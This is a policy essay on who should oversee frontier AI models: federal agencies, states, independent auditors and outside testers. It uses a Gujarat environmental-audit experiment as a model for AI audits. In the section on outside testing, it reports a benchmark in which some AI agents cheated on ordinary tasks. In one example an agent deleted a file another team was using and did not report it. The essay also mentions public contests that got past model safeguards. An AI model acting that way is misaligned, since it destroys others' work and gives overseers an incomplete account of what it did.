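The Trump administration briefly considered a much stricter review process than the one it adopted. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a possible process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", CSIS reports. The June order made the review voluntary and did not make anyone responsible for proving that a model was safe.

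The main objection to relying on federal agencies is that they answer to a president who may not want to use their powers, or may use them against a company he dislikes. Secrecy makes both problems harder to detect. The White House's framework for frontier models and CAISI's recent safety findings, for example, remain unpublished.

Congress could answer much of this objection by requiring agencies to publish results and letting companies challenge orders in court. Those protections work better against a hostile administration than an inactive one, because courts can overturn an unjustified order but rarely force an agency to use an enforcement power. If the commerce secretary received an alarming report and did nothing, the public would need someone else to act.

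### States

States can act without federal approval. In 2025 their legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Voters in most states elect their attorney general, who can sue a developer regardless of the president's view of the case. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. Republican attorneys general were also pursuing the company, so state enforcement doesn't depend on one party.

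CSIS calls the states laboratories of democracy and thinks their experiments should inform federal law. It finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. This is good evidence of what legislators can pass, but much weaker evidence of which rules make AI safer, because the three enacted laws are new and two have not taken effect.

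John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) supports the states' general approach. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A state can require a company to explain its tests without first deciding which tests will still be useful in two years.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects the laws of California, New York and Illinois to influence companies well beyond those states. It compares these laws with the European Union's privacy law, which many companies followed worldwide because running separate systems was harder.

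If every developer follows Illinois's rules everywhere, opponents can object that people in Texas live under a policy they had no vote on. Trump complained in his December 2025 order about states regulating beyond their borders. Supporters of the state laws can reply that companies are free to run separate procedures, and that Texans have representatives in Congress, which can override Illinois at any time. This is a fair reply, though the point about Congress is weaker when its members can't agree.

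States also lack people who can test frontier models, which makes it difficult for them to find a dangerous model before anything goes wrong. They can still sue, since an attorney general can hire experts or use what a company has already admitted. California's plan to certify private assessors is partly a way around the lack of state testers.

### The cost of following several state laws

Companies object to a patchwork of state laws because of the cost, but they would pay for some of the same work under a single federal law. An estimate of the patchwork's cost should therefore include only the extra expense of complying with each state's law after the first, not the full cost of writing a safety framework.

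Much of the work of complying with the three frontier laws overlaps. A developer that can report an incident within New York's 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline, and a framework detailed enough for New York will cover most of what California requires. The developer still has to file with separate offices and pay lawyers to follow each state's changes. Illinois's audit adds a real expense, but so would the FRONTIER Act.

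The extra cost would rise quickly if states began to require different things. If Illinois and New York both required an audit, but one wanted the auditor to rerun tests and the other wanted certification of the company's management, a developer might need two audits. CSIS found only small differences between the enacted frontier laws and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, which suggests that legislators have mostly been copying each other. That comparison does not show the cost of state AI laws on other subjects, such as hiring or chatbots, where the rules vary much more.

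METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in their inquiry at OpenAI. That is 0.08 per cent of $500 million, the lowest yearly revenue at which Illinois could require a company to have an audit. The figure leaves out staff time on both sides, and investigating one attack is a different job from a yearly audit. Still, it suggests that companies of this size can afford the technical part of outside scrutiny.

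### Independent assessors

Specialist groups such as METR have technical skills that most government offices lack, and they don't report to the president or a governor. Brundage and colleagues, Fathom and State Senator Jerry McNerney want such groups to have a larger role. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have required a licensed private body to assess the largest developers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers this stricter than the European Union's AI Act, which it says relies on a company's own declaration that it complies.

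An assessor can be independent of politicians and still depend on the company it assesses. METR's report on the July attack describes this kind of dependence on OpenAI. The company first agreed to a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice. On the last visit, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps in what they had seen. OpenAI also gave METR free computing credits.

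The arrangement didn't stop METR from publishing a report that embarrassed OpenAI. But the researchers got the better data because OpenAI wanted to cooperate. A company with more to hide could have ended the inquiry after the first two days.

A law can solve the problem of access by giving assessors a right to records, as the FRONTIER Act would. Payment is a harder problem, because if developers choose and pay their assessors, a strict assessor may lose work to a lenient one. Economists have tested a way to prevent this in a very different industry.

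### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires some highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the factory hires and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

The existing audit system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently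 not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers had randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
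- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

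Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the new rules changed how auditors behaved and didn't simply attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules had also reduced their pollution. The average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of the spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

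### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in other industries. They also introduced their changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce each other. Repeat measurements, for instance, would be a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still brought an auditor more clients.

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators to developers, which is one of the four changes made in Gujarat. If the developer still paid the evaluator and nobody repeated the evaluator's tests, the evaluator might not behave as the auditors in Gujarat did.

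The experiment also depended on measurements that a second person could check. If an auditor recorded a low level of sulphur dioxide and an engineer found a high one at the same chimney ten days later, the regulator had good reason to doubt the auditor. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in the same way. A second tester could rerun the twenty break-in tasks on the same version of a model, if the developer had kept it, and compare the scores. But the FRONTIER Act's assessors would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no instrument can measure. A method based on Gujarat's would therefore suit the narrower Illinois audit better.

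The market for AI audits would be much smaller than Gujarat's, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of factories for them to visit. Only a few companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act, and perhaps three or four firms could assess them. Assigning those firms at random would stop a developer from dismissing a strict assessor, but the developer could still offer the firm well-paid consulting work unless the law banned it.

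Factories in Gujarat also had more to fear from an honest report. The regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which may explain why those plants cut their emissions most. A large developer that breaks its framework in Illinois faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Better auditing in Illinois might produce more truthful reports without changing developers' behaviour nearly as much.

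The findings about Gujarat's old system are probably the most useful for American legislators. Certificates, rotation and the threat of disqualification didn't keep auditors honest while their clients chose and paid them. Illinois also has the audited companies choose and pay their auditors, and it requires neither a certificate nor rotation. AI auditors may be more careful than those in Gujarat because they have reputations to protect, but the Illinois act does little to ensure this.

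In Gujarat, a cheap audit was often a sign that nobody had done the work. If AI developers can choose among auditors, they may drive down prices in the same way.

### Testing released systems from outside

Outsiders don't always need a developer's permission to assess a released model. Anyone can buy access, give the model the same tasks repeatedly, and publish the results.

The security company Gray Swan began doing this publicly on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, which the company runs on new models as they come out. One benchmark, used on 20 models so far, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 25 scenarios, which are set in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the tester asked an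 agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A business choosing between the two would want to know this, but would not learn it from the Illinois audit or the federal order.

Smaller differences in the published rate mean less. The rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in two of them and never in the others would score 8 per cent, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A model that cheated occasionally in every scenario could also score 8 per cent. The first model would be safe for most jobs and useless for a few, while the second would need monitoring on every job.

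Gray Swan also runs contests in which members of the public try to get past models' safeguards. In one that ended on November 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times. No state office could assemble that many testers. Contestants attack the models deliberately, though, so their success rates don't show how often ordinary users run into problems.

Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. The NSA's classified benchmarks have the same problem. Gray Swan also has a commercial reason not to offend the developers it ranks, even if it doesn't act on it, because it sells them tests. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers evaluations "rigorous enough to cite in your model card".

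The tracker tests models in Gray Swan's own environments. In the help-desk example, Gray Swan could have retested the model after the March update, but it would not have known that a customer had then connected the model to live machines, or that a hospital was using the model.

Tests of chatbots before the 2026 elections came closer to examining the products people use. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that had collected 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search tools by late October. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters were asking.

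In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The tools also failed to answer 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, but only 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

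NPR reported the companies' responses in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's website. The disagreement shows how easily an outside tester can assess something slightly different from the deployed system. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so public criticism may have had some effect without a regulator's involvement.

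Other groups got quite different rates. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29 per cent of answers to general questions in English. More than half of the faulted answers were only incomplete or unclear. The share of all answers that were inaccurate or outdated was 12 per cent, close to Gardner's figure. Forum AI tested four chatbots in the spring with its own questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

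All three studies could be accurate. They used different questions and counted different things as failures, so nobody can use them to tell whether chatbots improved between May and October. To find that out, testers would need to ask the same questions in the same way at regular intervals and count errors by the same rule.

Outsiders also can't see real conversations. They can estimate how often a chatbot gives a wrong polling date when asked, but only the company knows how many voters asked. To measure the harm, a state would need the company's logs, with voters' names removed.

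### Dividing the work by task

Few people want one body to do everything. The argument in Congress and the states is increasingly about who should do which part.

| Task | Who would do it, and who supports that |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | NIST (Senator Cantwell); states, as test beds for a federal law (CSIS) |
| Testing | Government experts (Senator Klobuchar); government evaluators inside companies (Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer); federally funded research centres (Mingyan Liu); independent verification organizations (Senator Schiff) |
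| Auditing | A firm the developer hires (Illinois); an evaluator the government assigns (Trahan) |
| Investigating | State attorneys general with subpoenas (California's attorney general, Rob Bonta); independent researchers (METR) |
| Ordering a halt | The commerce secretary (Obernolte and Trahan); the government, after convincing a court (Anthropic); a state, in an emergency (Newsom's advisers) |

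**Setting standards.** A federal agency is well placed to decide how testers measure and report results, because results are much more useful when everyone measures them the same way. Bailey's concern about fast-changing technology is a reason to keep the list of required tests out of the statute, where only Congress could update it. The same goes for the definition of a frontier model. European regulators can designate a smaller model as dangerous, according to CSIS, while the official in charge under the FRONTIER Act could only raise the computing threshold. If the federal standard were a maximum as well as a minimum, states could not try stricter rules, and Congress would lose the experiments that CSIS wants it to learn from.

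Testing is harder to assign to one body because the necessary knowledge is scattered. Government specialists know about weapons, companies like Gray Swan can test released models in large numbers, and a hospital knows what its own system is supposed to do. The University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis program itself. Most hospitals couldn't do that alone, but a state could require them to use an assessor, who would work inside the hospital, the one place that neither federal testers nor the developer's auditor can easily reach.

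Auditing suits private firms, provided that someone checks their work. Following Gujarat's example, the government could choose the auditor, pay it from a fund that developers finance, and have a second team repeat a random share of the audits. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws, so states know how to collect the money. CAISI could supply the second team, but its current budget would make that difficult.

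When something goes wrong, an investigator needs both Bonta's legal power and METR's technical skill. Aviation offers a partial solution to the companies' fear of being sued, because federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar board for AI would need its own legal right to obtain developers' logs. Attorneys general would still have to gather evidence for their cases, but the public would learn what happened without waiting years for a trial.

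The power to stop a model is the most disputed point. Under Liu's plan for the Federation of American Scientists, research centres would assess models and government agencies would keep the final decision. The July text of the FRONTIER Act similarly has private firms assess models and the commerce secretary decide whether to suspend them.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge before it could act. A short emergency order from the secretary could keep the model off sale until the hearing, but the secretary might refuse to issue one. That possibility is the best argument for giving states the power to halt a model too. California could order a developer to stop serving people in the state, and a company that can identify its customers' locations could obey without shutting the model down elsewhere. But if the danger were a cyberattack, the model could still attack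 Californian computers from Nevada.
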